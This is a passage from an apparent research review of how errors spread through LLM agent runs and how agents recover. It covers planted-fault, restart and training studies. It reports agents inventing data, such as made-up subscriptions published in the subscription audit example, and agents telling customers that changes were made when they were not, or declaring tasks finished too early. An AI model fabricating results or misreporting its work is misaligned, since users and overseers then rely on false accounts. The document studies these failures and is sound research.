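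Other remedies did less well. Asking models to recheck their totals helped the Gemma3 models at first, but used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from rechecking and sometimes made arithmetic errors while doing it. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but a running sum suits this remedy unusually well because the last total is the only history the task requires.

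Whether the effect matters in real agent work is less certain. Sinha and colleagues read labelled failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. They concede that these judgements are subjective. An agent that repeats a bad search may be influenced by its earlier attempts, or it may be unable to generate a better one.

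### What later experiments found

Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, ran a more realistic test with Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They paused runs partway through and inserted failed actions and their error messages into the history, without changing the simulated house or the number of remaining actions. For comparison, they inserted the same amount of neutral text.

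| Turns inserted | Failed actions: change in success | Neutral text: change in success |
|---|---|---|
| One | −4.7 and −4.3 points | −0.9 and −2.3 points |
| Two | −5.7 and −6.0 points | −3.8 and −3.0 points |
| Three | −8.2 and −8.8 points | −5.6 and −5.9 points |

The first figure in each cell is for insertions a quarter of the way through the run and the second is for insertions halfway. The failures themselves lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 points beyond the effect of the extra text. The raw gap is much larger, with runs without errors succeeding 40.1% of the time and those with the most error text 6.7%. Most of that gap probably arises because harder tasks cause both more errors and more failures. The inserted errors came with messages, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of silent errors.

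Some evidence goes against the claim that thinking fixes the problem. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that both ordinary and reasoning models were less likely to get an item right when more of their earlier items were wrong. But the study used the models' own errors instead of planting them, so difficult problems could explain some of the pattern.

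Seeing an error can also help. According to *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had already recovered from one error recovered unaided from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. But *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small models repeat a call they have just seen fail. Clearing the context would remove the bad example, but also the information about what went wrong.

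Shortening the context can also hurt performance. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on tasks of up to 32 steps. In the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. But giving models a shortened history made success fall faster as tasks grew longer, the opposite of what Sinha and colleagues found. Mittal attributes this to the models losing earlier reasoning they still needed.

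Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, varied both channels at once. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications that agents operate through code. They paused runs just after an agent had changed a database, then either kept or undid the change. Independently, they made the agent's history report that the change had succeeded or failed. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, and between them completed this share of the tasks:

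| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing from the database | 28% | 45% |
| Change present in the database | 49% | 38% |

A report of success helped when it was true and did harm when it was false. The effect of the context therefore depends on the stored data, and a model that treats the two as separate risks will predict that effect incorrectly. However, the success and failure messages differed in more than truth, because the failure message stated that no data had changed.

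In a second experiment, an agent had entered a wrong value in the stored data. Models that took over with the original history got 50% of the remaining target values right. When Pakhomov and colleagues rewrote the history to say that the agent had entered the correct value, the models got 44% right. With a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value, they got 66% right. The note appeared to come from the user, so the models may have given it more weight.

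### What would refute each model

| Model | What it assumes | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks (*p^N*) | All checks have the same pass rate, and none affects another | Checks with clearly different pass rates, or complete success more or less often than the product of those rates |
| Root with dependents | Dependents always fail after a root failure, and are otherwise independent | Dependents that pass after the root has failed, or that fail together when it has passed |
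| Transmission | Every arrow carries any error with the same probability *t*, independently of the others | Different errors at the same step spreading at different rates, or dependents going wrong together |
| Self-conditioning | Errors in the history lower accuracy even on steps that don't use the wrong results | Equal accuracy with faulty and corrected histories, when length and stored data are the same |

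A good fit to average success rates is weak evidence for any of these assumptions. In Mittal's study, a curve of the form *p^N* fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, even though accuracy per step fell within the longer runs. A better test would run the same task many times and record every checkpoint in each run. SaaS-Bench includes up to three attempts per task for four models, which is too few to estimate how 10 to 20 checkpoints depend on one another.

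Even many repeated runs would not show whether two checkpoints fail together because one error caused the other or because the agent misunderstood something that affected both. An agent that doesn't know how an accounting program treats companies could create the wrong type of customer and, separately, the wrong type of supplier. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter has to plant an error in one result, leave everything else alone and see which later results change.

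## Experiments that trace an error through the graph

Some researchers have planted errors in workflows with known dependencies. Others have traced agents' own mistakes through the dependency graph. Both kinds of study find that errors spread, but their results appear to differ on which steps matter most.

### Planting a fault at every step

In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) planted faults in workflows that a language model had designed. The model split reasoning, mathematics and programming problems into subtasks and arranged them in a graph. At each node, a language model handled one subtask, sometimes with a tool such as web search, and each arrow passed one node's output to another. The last node produced the answer.

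For each node *n*, Ro and colleagues ran the workflow normally and kept the final answer, *y*. They then planted a fault in the node, reran everything after it and obtained a second answer, *y*′. The node's vulnerability is the average loss of accuracy (Δ) over the planted faults:

vulnerability(*n*) = E[Δ(*y*, *y*′)]

The researchers turned off random sampling in the models so that ordinary variation between runs would not be mistaken for the effect of a fault. The experiment covered more than 100 graphs and produced over 15,000 execution traces.

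| What goes wrong | How the experimenters imitated it | Share of faults |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads its instruction or role | They changed the node's instruction | 28.63% |
| The agent loses earlier information | They removed some or all of the history from earlier nodes | 18.68% |
| The agent reasons or executes badly | They replaced the node's output with a faulty or inconsistent one | 52.69% |

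The shares come from an earlier study of failures in multi-agent systems. Ro and colleagues left out failures such as an agent repeating a step or not stopping when it should, and rescaled the shares of the remaining failures.

Faults in final nodes did the most damage, followed by faults in initial nodes and then intermediate nodes. Ro and colleagues explain that later nodes can often correct an intermediate error, but no node comes after the final one to correct its errors. Initial nodes also have later nodes after them, but misreading the task at the start can affect all the work that follows. Nodes that combine many inputs were also more vulnerable, while the number of direct dependents made little or no difference.

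The method partly explains the result for final nodes. More than half of the planted faults replace a node's output, and the final node's output is the answer. No later step can mask such a fault, so final nodes were likely to come out worst.

### Checking only some of the steps

Ro and colleagues used these results to decide where to place verifiers. A verifier is a program, model or person that judges whether a step or a run is correct. Theirs were all language models, which criticised an answer, compared several or debated them. Applying one to a single output could multiply the cost by up to 53.2 and the time by up to 28.9, so checking every node would be very expensive.

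Checking can also make the result worse. Accuracy on a set of tool-using tasks was 65.8% without a verifier. It fell to 39.7% when a judge model wrote a new answer based on several candidates, but rose to 71.4% when the same model chose one of the candidates instead.

With a budget for *k* checks, Sherlock checks the final node first, then the initial node, then the intermediate nodes with the most inputs. This raised accuracy more than random or evenly spaced checks with the same budget. A small trained model chooses the verifier for each node. Its training reward is the gain in accuracy minus λ times the cost, where λ reflects how much the user cares about cost.

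Sherlock also saves time through speculative execution, in which later nodes start before the verifier has finished. If the verifier then changes the output substantially, the system discards the work that depended on it and reruns those nodes. This is worthwhile when verifiers leave most outputs largely unchanged. If each output has probability *m* of being left largely unchanged, the expected waste is (1 − *m*) times the cost of the work done ahead. At *m* = 0.8, running ten dollars' worth of steps ahead wastes two dollars on average.

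Ro and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 18.3% over workflows without verification. Verification cost 26.0% less than with AFlow, a method that searches for a good workflow by trial and error. Speculative execution cut the average time to a verified answer by 21.9% to 48.7%, depending on the benchmark. The main model was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so stronger agents may gain less from the same checks.

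Speculative execution is also easier with text than with business records, because a system can discard a paragraph but may not be able to take back a payment or an email. For instruction-following and tool-using tasks, Sherlock checks whether an output has changed substantially by measuring how many words the two versions share in the same order. This measure could miss a change in an invoice from $600 to $900, since nearly all the words would stay the same. For code and mathematics, where the measure worked no better than chance, Sherlock reruns the dependent steps after any revision.

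### Mistakes that pass from one question to another

*AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies mistakes that agents make on their own. It has three data-analysis tasks with 58 questions in total, and the agent receives all of a task's questions at once. In the travel task, the agent gets advertising images and records of who clicked on them. One question asks it to group the images by what they show. Others ask which audiences respond to which kind of image and how to divide the advertising budget.

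Kłeczek and colleagues generated the data from a hidden specification, so they know the right answers and which answers build on which. Three language models each grade every answer at 0, 1, 2 or 5 points, and the median is the answer's score. Any score below 5 is a failure.

The error analysis covers Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses and with three runs per task. The agents gave 696 answers, of which 252 failed, and lost 843 of the 3,480 available points. Kłeczek and colleagues sorted the failures into four classes:

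| Class | Definition | Share of failures | Share of points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | The question inherited no wrong result, and no other question failed by reusing its result | 59.9% | 57.8% |
| Root | The question inherited no wrong result, but at least one other question failed by reusing its result | 13.5% | 13.3% |
| True dependency | The question inherited a wrong result from a question it legitimately depends on | 26.2% | 28.5% |
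| False dependency | The question failed by using a result from a question it does not legitimately depend on | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Each root error caused about two other questions to fail on average. In one run, Opus 4.8 looked at a single image, wrote a list of twelve generic labels and sorted all the images into them. It found at most four of the six groups of subjects. Four later answers about audiences, budgets and creative strategy relied on this sorting, and all four failed.

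The only false dependency came from GPT-5.6 Sol. It based one answer on visitors grouped by home city, though the question called for grouping them by interest and it had already built those groups.

A root's error often did not affect all of its dependents. In the travel and customer-support tasks, 29% to 64% of the questions whose grades relied on a root's result failed because of the root's error, depending on the task and the agent. In the e-commerce task, four of seven did.

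Agents answered some later questions correctly despite an earlier error because those questions didn't depend on the part that was wrong. In several runs, the agent was asked which customer problems lacked approved documentation, and it listed the two real ones and two spurious ones. A later question required only the workarounds for the two real problems, so the agent still earned full marks on it. In other cases, the agent didn't reuse the faulty result. In one run, Opus 4.8 failed a question by dividing visitors into groups that were too broad, then built better groups for three later questions and got all three right.

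True and false dependencies account for 29% of the lost points. Recovering all of those points would raise the agents' combined score from 76% to 83%. Stopping errors from passing between questions would probably gain less, because some of those questions might have failed for other reasons. However, the 29% leaves out some of the spread between steps, because each question takes several steps and an error that spreads only within one question counts as independent.

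The mistakes that spread also differed in kind. In independent failures, 63% of the lost points came from misreading what the question required, such as comparing the wrong months. Among roots, 61% came from misusing or avoiding the database functions that have a language model read text or images. A misread requirement usually affects one answer, but many answers may use the same set of image labels.

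### Early steps, late steps and chokepoints

More work depends on early steps and chokepoints, so errors there might be expected to do the most harm. AvalancheBench supports this for chokepoints. On the travel task, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 30% of the available points to independent mistakes in Snowflake's harness, CoCo, and only 23% in OpenAI's Codex. But its total loss was 30% in CoCo and 41% in Codex, because none of its mistakes in CoCo spread. In CoCo, the agent described each image before deciding on the groups, whereas in Codex it used a fixed list of labels, and the grouping question became the root of later errors in two of the three runs.

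Sherlock's results seem to contradict this, since errors in final nodes did the most damage and the number of dependents hardly mattered, but the two studies measure damage differently. Sherlock measures damage to a single final answer, which counts as wrong only once, however many paths carry the error to it. AvalancheBench gives each question its own points, as SaaS-Bench does for the invoices and the payment, so one early error can lose points several times. If a wrong customer record spoils ten invoices, the firm has ten wrong invoices, even if no later step uses them.

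*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many agents repeated or relied on a planted error, and found that the result depended heavily on where the error was planted. The study tested two systems in which a central supervising agent exchanges messages with several workers. An error planted in the supervisor reached every agent in both systems. When the error was planted in a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in one system and 15.9% in the other. A system could still give a correct final answer even if some of its agents had repeated or relied on the error.

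A shared source of error can also do more damage to the final answer. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three Qwen models in six kinds of multi-agent workflow, on questions that require facts from several documents. Some workflows contain feedback loops, so Yu and colleagues treat each call to an agent as a separate node, which turns the loops into a directed acyclic graph. Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when they put a factual error in the input that the agents share, and by about 2 to 4 points when they gave the error to only one agent.

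In the second case, the other agents still had the correct information. This may also explain why the number of dependents mattered so little in Sherlock. An error in a node with many dependents does less harm if those dependents can get the right information elsewhere. Invoices that all use one customer record have no second source for that information.

Early steps can also cause many failures simply because agents make more mistakes there. Suppose agents make 60 early errors and 20 late ones, and half of the early errors and 90% of the late ones ruin a run. The early errors then cause 30 failures and the late ones 18, even though a late error is more likely to ruin a run.

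In one set of failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the median fault entered 18% of the way through the run. Sherlock found that faults in final nodes do the most damage. The two findings are compatible because planting faults shows how much damage an error does at a given step, while studying failed runs shows where the failures began.

### Whether later steps can repair an error

Faults at Sherlock's intermediate nodes may also have done less harm because they were easy to notice. If an experimenter gives a node a different instruction or removes its context, the output may not fit the rest of the task, and a later node can ignore it. A customer record of the wrong type looks normal, so later steps have no such cue. This explanation is plausible, but the published results for position combine all three types of fault, so they don't show whether the more visible ones were easier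 to repair.

Other experiments suggest that whether an error spreads depends on what else the agents know. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models in turn write about topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, with each model seeing the earlier answers. The models could draw on their own knowledge of these topics. From one model to the next, 54.6% of the tracked claims were corrected or weakened, and only 7.3% got worse. Another 15.2% disappeared or became less accurate through needless correction.

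Part of that improvement may come from the order of the models, because a more accurate model at the end of the chain would lower the error score even if it corrected nothing. The average score in the third position matches the average score of Llama 3 70B to six decimal places, which implies that Llama always went third. The scores also imply that GPT-5.3, which had the highest error score, always went first.

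Xie and colleagues planted an outdated but plausible notice that a data source had moved, an error that agents could not correct from general knowledge. In five of the six systems they tested, including some with a reviewer, every agent ended up repeating or relying on the notice. They also fitted a model of how the error spread. For a chain of agents, the transmission probability β, the chance that an agent adopts the error from an affected neighbour in one round, was 0.92. The recovery probability δ, the chance that the agent later drops the error, was 0.005.

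Among experiments that plant errors, *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to reproducing a wrong stored record. It uses simulated airline and shop systems in which an agent handles customers' requests. In one test, the agent tries to change a flight reservation, and the tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged. The agent can discover this by opening the reservation again.

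In 101 of 141 runs, the agent went on to treat the change as made, for example by telling the customer that it had changed the flight. In 57 of those runs, it never saw the unchanged reservation. In 27, it saw the reservation only after relying on the false report, and in the other 17 it had already seen the reservation before relying on the report. When the agent was GPT-5.6 Luna, it saw the unchanged reservation in time in all 29 runs and relied on the false report in one. DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't see the reservation in any of its 30 runs and relied on the false report in all of them.

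When He and colleagues removed an interface cue that prompted agents to reread the reservation, agents relied on the false report in all 115 runs, up from 76.

But agents can also miss a contradiction within their context. In another test, the tool returned a round trip with the return flight dated before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same record, and the agents used the wrong one in all 149 runs. An agent that has both dates in context still has to compare them to catch the error.

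### Planted and natural errors

*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that researchers plant faults because many natural ones are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. But the experimenter then decides what goes wrong and where. Sherlock's mix of faults imitates how often each type occurs, but Ro and colleagues planted faults in every node, so their results can't show which nodes agents would get wrong by themselves.

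When an experimenter plants an error, the agent also lacks the misunderstanding that would have produced it naturally. In the SaaS-Bench run, the same misunderstanding led Opus 4.6 to create the wrong type of customer and to accept the balance report. If an experimenter had secretly changed a correct record to the wrong type, the agent might have noticed that the name no longer matched what it had entered. In other cases, a planted error could be harder to catch, because the agent's history would contain no warning like Opus 4.6's note that the company field looked empty.

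Planted faults are also better for comparing workflows than for predicting how much damage an error will do. Yu and colleagues measured how strongly each agent's output changed when its input changed, then combined these responses along the paths of the graph. For the three models, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a method that went directly from the planted error to the final output. But the predicted changes were off by an average of 0.22 to 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly better than the other method's 0.25 to 0.26.

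Fixing a naturally occurring fault gives more direct evidence of how much harm it was doing. *AgentEval* (2026) describes a pilot in which engineers traced 23% of one agent's failures to a bug that cut off text during policy retrieval. Fixing the bug lowered the agent's failure rate by 8 percentage points.

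## Experiments that hand an agent a run already gone wrong

Most recovery experiments avoid the drawbacks of planted errors by using mistakes that agents made themselves. The experimenter replays a failed run to some point after the mistake, hands control to an agent and sees whether it can still complete the task. Hu and colleagues did this in their OS-RecoveryEval benchmark, where the agent takes over up to 25 steps after the error.

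### How the restarts work

Six agents attempted the 184 tasks in *MyPCBench*, whose simulated desktop holds the bank account, email, calendar and shopping history of one fictional office manager. Each agent tried each task three times. When an agent failed a task all three times, Hu and colleagues kept its attempt with the highest partial score, which gave them 619 failed runs.

Ten graduate students marked the root error in each run and repaired any earlier, unrelated mistakes, so that only one root error remained. The software then restored the starting state, replayed the recorded actions up to and including the root error, and continued for 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 more steps, a number called the restart depth. Hu and colleagues skipped a depth if the run had ended by then or the error had already become obvious, which left 2,250 restart states.

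The agent that had made the mistake then took over, with the replayed steps as its history. It did so three times from each state, with a different message each time:

- **No hint:** continue from the current state and complete the task.
- **Notice:** an earlier step contains an error that caused the task to fail, so find it, fix it and complete the task.
- **Location:** the same notice, with the step number, the application and the type of error.

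A run counted as a recovery only if GPT-5.6 Terra judged that it met every criterion for the task. In a sample of 245 runs, the model and human graders each passed 29, but the two sets had only 22 runs in common. Disagreements of that size matter when an agent has only a handful of recoveries.

### The subscription audit

One of the failed runs came from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The user wanted the agent to find every recurring charge in his bank account and write a memo listing the three or four most expensive. It then had to post a self-mocking update on a professional network, including the number of open positions in his betting account.

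At step 4, the bank's bill-pay page listed seven automatic payments, but the agent didn't open any of them and looked at the investment holdings instead. The root error came at step 14, when the agent decided that it had dealt with the recurring charges and left the bank. At step 32, it typed four subscriptions with prices into a document, including Netflix and a gym membership. None of the four appeared in any of the applications. The agent saved the memo at step 54 and published the list at step 64.

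The bank's records were correct throughout, so this error began as missing information. An agent restarted at a depth of 15 or less would find no false records and could succeed by returning to the bank before writing the memo. At depth 20 or 25, the memo would already contain the invented list.

By the end of the run, the public post was the most visible sign of the error, but an agent that edited only the post would leave a false memo in the user's documents. Hu and colleagues call this symptom patching, or repairing the visible result of an error but not its source. Repairing the source would require going back to the bank, reading the seven payments and rewriting the memo. Even then, the post would still claim that the agent had checked the betting account, which it had never opened.

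### Noticing, locating and repairing

The three messages help separate the stages of recovery. An agent without a hint has to notice that something is wrong, find the source and repair it. The notice removes the first stage, and the location removes the second.

| Model | Tasks solved from a normal start | Restart states | Noticed an error, no hint | Recovered, no hint | Recovered, notice | Recovered, location |
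|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 69 | 37.7% | 21.7% | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 139 | 33.1% | 23.7% | 30.2% | 41.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 175 | 30.9% | 12.0% | 18.3% | 31.4% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 613 | 28.1% | 4.6% | 6.4% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 571 | 19.8% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 683 | 20.2% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

An agent gets credit for noticing if its reasoning mentions a problem in the earlier work at any point after the restart, even if it doesn't identify the actual error. The agents met this generous standard in only 19.8% to 37.7% of states.

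Across all the states, the notice raised the number of recoveries from 102 to 145, and the location raised it to 226. Hu and colleagues conclude that finding the error is the main obstacle to diagnosis. This seems right, though the location message also included the type of error, such as "Fabricate Data", which may account for some of the improvement. Repair is also difficult, since the three strongest models still failed in 58% to 69% of states even when told where the error was.

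Totals across all six models are of little use for judging strong agents, because 83% of the states came from the three weakest models. An agent that solves 5% of tasks from a normal start will rarely finish one from a damaged state, whatever hint it receives.

Recovery also depended on the type of error. In restarts immediately after the root error, 33 of the 48 unaided recoveries involved slips such as clicking the wrong button or mistyping a value. No agent recovered from a planning error unaided. The notice mostly helped agents that had misread something on the screen, while the location mostly helped those with a bad plan.

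Errors in ending the run caused 23.5% of the failures, or about 145, and agents recovered from only two of them, even when told where the error was. Slightly more than half of these runs had used up their action budget. In the other 67 or so, the agent had stopped or reported success too early. Even if both recoveries came from this group, agents recovered from at most 3% of their false beliefs that the task was finished. Hu and colleagues don't break these cases down by model, so the weaker agents may account for much of the result.

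*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that noticing an error is different from repairing it. Its benchmark, GUI-RobustEval, restarts agents up to five steps after an error in 1,216 test cases. When GPT 5.1 was paired with Jedi-7B, a small model that locates where to click on the screen, it recognised the error about as often as it did alone (34.6% of cases against 33.9%), but its average recovery rate was 40% instead of 16%.

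### Returning to the source

In 1,539 of the 2,250 states, the error had passed through at least two applications. In runs from these states, agents returned to the application where the error began 33% of the time without a hint, 39% with the notice and 93% with the location. The agent had returned to that application in every run that recovered, but only 9% of runs with the location recovered.

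The best models may do better than the 9% figure, which Hu and colleagues don't break down by model. With the same hint, the three strongest models recovered 31% to 42% of all their states.

Among the runs that returned to the source, about one in ten recovered under each condition (10.2% without a hint, 13.0% with the notice and 9.7% with the location). Hu and colleagues infer that giving agents the location gets them to the right place but doesn't make the repair easier. However, the agents that went back unaided may have been working on easier cases, while nearly all the agents given the location went back, including those working on hard cases. If so, the location could help with the repair even though the recovery rates are similar.

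Hu and colleagues also apply the label "symptom patching" to the 67% of unaided runs that never returned. That is probably too broad, because agents expressed awareness of an error in only about 24% of unaided runs across all the states. In many of the runs that never returned, the agent was probably carrying on with the task without knowing that anything was wrong.

### Why recovery falls with distance

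No agent recovered unaided at depth 25. Hu and colleagues attribute much of this to the agents keeping only the latest 20 screenshots, which by then no longer include the one from the root error. The counts by depth are only weak evidence that recovery collapses suddenly.

| Steps after the root error | All six models | Three strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 of 619 (7.8%) | 32 of 137 (23.4%) |
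| 5 | 24 of 483 (5.0%) | 17 of 86 (19.8%) |
| 10 | 16 of 401 (4.0%) | 11 of 66 (16.7%) |
| 15 | 9 of 320 (2.8%) | 6 of 45 (13.3%) |
| 20 | 5 of 247 (2.0%) | 3 of 30 (10.0%) |
| 25 | 0 of 180 (0%) | 0 of 19 (0%) |

At depth 25, 161 of the 180 states came from the three weakest models, which rarely recovered even at depth 0. The other 19 came from the strongest three, whose recovery rate fell by about 3.4 percentage points every five steps up to depth 20. If that trend had continued, they would have recovered in 6.6% of their states at depth 25, or about one of the 19. At that rate, there would be about a 27% chance of seeing no recoveries.

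The depth at which the root error's screenshot leaves the window also doesn't exactly match the results. At depth 20, twenty newer screenshots have followed it, so by a strict count it has already left the window. Hu and colleagues treat depth 20 as the boundary, and agents recovered in five states there. The most useful evidence may also be in a different screenshot. In the subscription audit, the page listing the seven payments appeared ten steps before the root error, so it had left the window by depth 10.

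An agent restarted further from the error also has more work to undo, and the later restart points include only errors that stayed hidden that long. Bu and colleagues found that agents recover less often as this distance grows, even while the evidence of the error is still in view. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed the task in 46.1% of cases when restarted one step after the error, and in 33.5% when restarted five steps after it.

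A longer replay also gives the agent more of its own mistaken reasoning to read. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) tested this on command-line tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed. Five stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, started from the files and settings it had left behind. They did worse if they also received a summary of its actions, and worst if they received the full history. They averaged 11.2%, compared with 26.3% from a clean start on the original benchmark. The models are old by late 2026 standards, and the tasks GPT-4o mini failed may have been harder than average, which would exaggerate the drop.

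Restarting agents from the same states with a longer window, or with the missing screenshot restored, would test the lost-evidence explanation directly. Hu and colleagues did neither, so their experiment can't separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of distance.

### Few failures from the best models

Only 27 of the failed runs came from GPT 5.5, each on a task it had failed three times. When restarted immediately after the root error, it recovered in seven of them (26%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 45%). These are the hardest tasks for GPT 5.5, so the rate doesn't show how well it would recover from an occasional mistake on a task it can usually do. Its rate is slightly lower than Claude Opus 4.8's, but this doesn't show that it is worse at recovery, because each model was restarted from its own failures.

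The harness also affects which failures enter the test. GPT-5.5 fully solved 29.3% of the tasks in the original *MyPCBench* experiments but 85.0% in those of Hu and colleagues, who used a different harness, a larger step budget and another judge. With the original setup, their test would have included many more GPT-5.5 failures, many of them probably easier.

Some states may also be beyond repair, for example if the agent has sent a payment it can't reverse. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) checks for this by cutting a run short at successive points and applying a known correct repair. The share of runs the repair could rescue varied between benchmarks, and between two domains of the same benchmark. Hu and colleagues report no such check, so even a perfect agent might score below 100% on their test.

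Researchers can also restart a run just before the error for comparison, which shows how often the agent would have succeeded without it. *AndroidFlux* (Lim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) did this with phone agents, using 312 errors that a model had located.

| Model | Success when restarted just before the error | Success when restarted just after it |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 40.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 47.1% | 37.8% |
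| GPT-5.6 Terra | 46.2% | 42.6% |
| Gemini Flash 3.8 | 58.3% | 61.5% |

A fresh error lowered GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate only a little and had no measurable effect on Gemini Flash 3.8's, yet both models still failed many of the tasks. A low success rate after an error can therefore be mostly due to the difficulty of the task. The same may be true of OS-RecoveryEval, which doesn't include restarts from before the error for comparison. The phone experiment covers only the moment after the mistake, so it doesn't show what these models would do 25 steps later.

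### Undoing the error or carrying on

An agent that has found an error can return to an earlier state or continue from the current one. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, studied the first option on Linux and Windows desktops. They took successful runs, made the agent drift off course and tested whether it could restore the state from before the drift. A restoration counted as successful only if the screen matched the original and replaying the rest of the successful run completed the task. The replay could reveal a changed setting that the screen didn't show.

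Agents rarely restored the earlier state on their own. EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time. When Bang and colleagues asked agents to restore it and showed them the target, the average success rate was about 18 percentage points higher. This suggests that agents have some ability to undo their work but don't use it unprompted. The test understates what they can do unaided, because it doesn't count fixes that correct the mistake without restoring the earlier state.

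Adding a restoration step to ordinary runs had a small effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 70.3% of tasks to 71.8%, while EvoCUA-32B fell from 54.9% to 51.6%. Each figure is an average of two runs, and the changes are about the size of the variation between runs. A failed restoration can do harm by introducing an error that the agent doesn't notice and that affects later steps. In one case, a terminal window covered the font menu that the agent thought it had reopened, and the agent scrolled to find Times New Roman as if the menu were still there.

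Undoing a mistake may help less when it comes later in a run. In the phone experiments, Lim and colleagues either undid the error or left it in place and supplied the agent's next action, taken from a successful or a failed recovery. When the error came within the first three steps, undoing it raised the success rate by 8.8 percentage points, and an action from a successful recovery was no better than one from a failed recovery. When the error came after seven or more steps, undoing it added only 3.4 points, and an action from a successful recovery did 5.9 points better than one from a failed recovery. The 3.4- and 5.9-point gains have different baselines, so they don't show that supplying an action works better than undoing a late error.

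### Training agents to recover

Hu and colleagues suspected that agents recover poorly because their training consists mostly of successful runs. They developed a method called ReRail to produce examples of recovery.

ReRail starts with short desktop tasks from another benchmark, OSWorld. It represents each task as a dependency graph and carries it out correctly, recording every intermediate value. It then joins tasks so that a value originally given in the instructions has to come from another application. To test the automatic checks, it changes intermediate values and keeps only workflows whose checks catch at least half of the changes. This produced 477 workflows in which an early mistake could spread.

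The six agents attempted these workflows, and the software found the root error in each failure by comparing the run with the recorded values. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B then had up to 24 attempts to recover, with increasingly detailed hints. If every attempt failed, GPT-5.6 Terra tried once. Hu and colleagues removed the hints from the successful recoveries and trained Qwen on the resulting 8,577 examples, so the trained model had to produce the repair from the faulty history alone.

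Its unaided recovery rate on OS-RecoveryEval rose from 0.35% to 10.33%. Its success rate from a normal start also rose, from 9.2% to 24.5%, so part of the recovery gain may come from being a better agent in general. Training on the same amount of successful work raised the normal-start rate to 13.8% but left recovery at 0.35%, which suggests that the model learned something from examples of recovery that it doesn't learn from clean ones.

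Errors made by agents also seem to be better training material than errors made by people. Bu and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on 90,000 ordinary steps and 10,000 steps containing reflection on a mistake. The model recovered in 11.5% of test cases when the mistakes came from people and in 19.5% when they came from agents. In a separate comparison, however, a training set with 30% reflective steps gave worse results on ordinary tasks than one with none.

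The ReRail model recovered 26 of Kimi-K3's 175 failed states, while Kimi-K3 itself recovered 21. The difference is small, and the comparison favours the ReRail model because it used only tasks that Kimi-K3 had already failed three times. A different agent could do better on those tasks just because it has different weaknesses.

The training did not help with distant errors. On Qwen's own failures, recovery fell from 16.2% at depth 0 to 14.3%, 9.7% and 5.0% at depths 5, 10 and 15, and to zero at depths 20 and 25. The trained model also recovered from none of the 164 states at depths 20 and 25 in runs by Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B, although its training had included restarts at both depths. The loss of the screenshot could explain these zeros, but they could also continue the steady decline that began well before it disappeared.

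OS-RecoveryEval also can't measure how often a trained agent would undo correct work, because every restart state contains an error. One version of ReRail, trained without the recorded values and the tests of the checks, recovered more often than the full version (13.0%) but solved fewer tasks from a normal start (17.2%). Hu and colleagues attribute this to agents going back indiscriminately, which helps when there is always a mistake to find.

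## Studies of failed runs: where errors begin and how far they travel

Researchers can study the effects of a mistake by planting errors and restarting runs. To learn where mistakes begin in ordinary work, they have read thousands of failed runs and marked the step where each went wrong. Several of these studies find that errors begin early and go unnoticed for a while. But the studies define the start of a failure differently, and people who apply the same definition often pick different steps.

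### Marking the first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs: 1,851 command-line tasks, 565 software repairs and 102 analyses of biological data. They call the command-line tasks "computer use", but the agents typed commands in a terminal and did not use a graphical interface. The command-line and software repair runs came from five models released in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

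Annotators marked a step as wrong if the agent committed to a decision rather than just reading something, the decision was wrong given the information the agent had at the time, and it led away from any path that could still solve the task. Two annotators looked for the first wrong step in each run, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement was fairly good, with a Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement) of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was.

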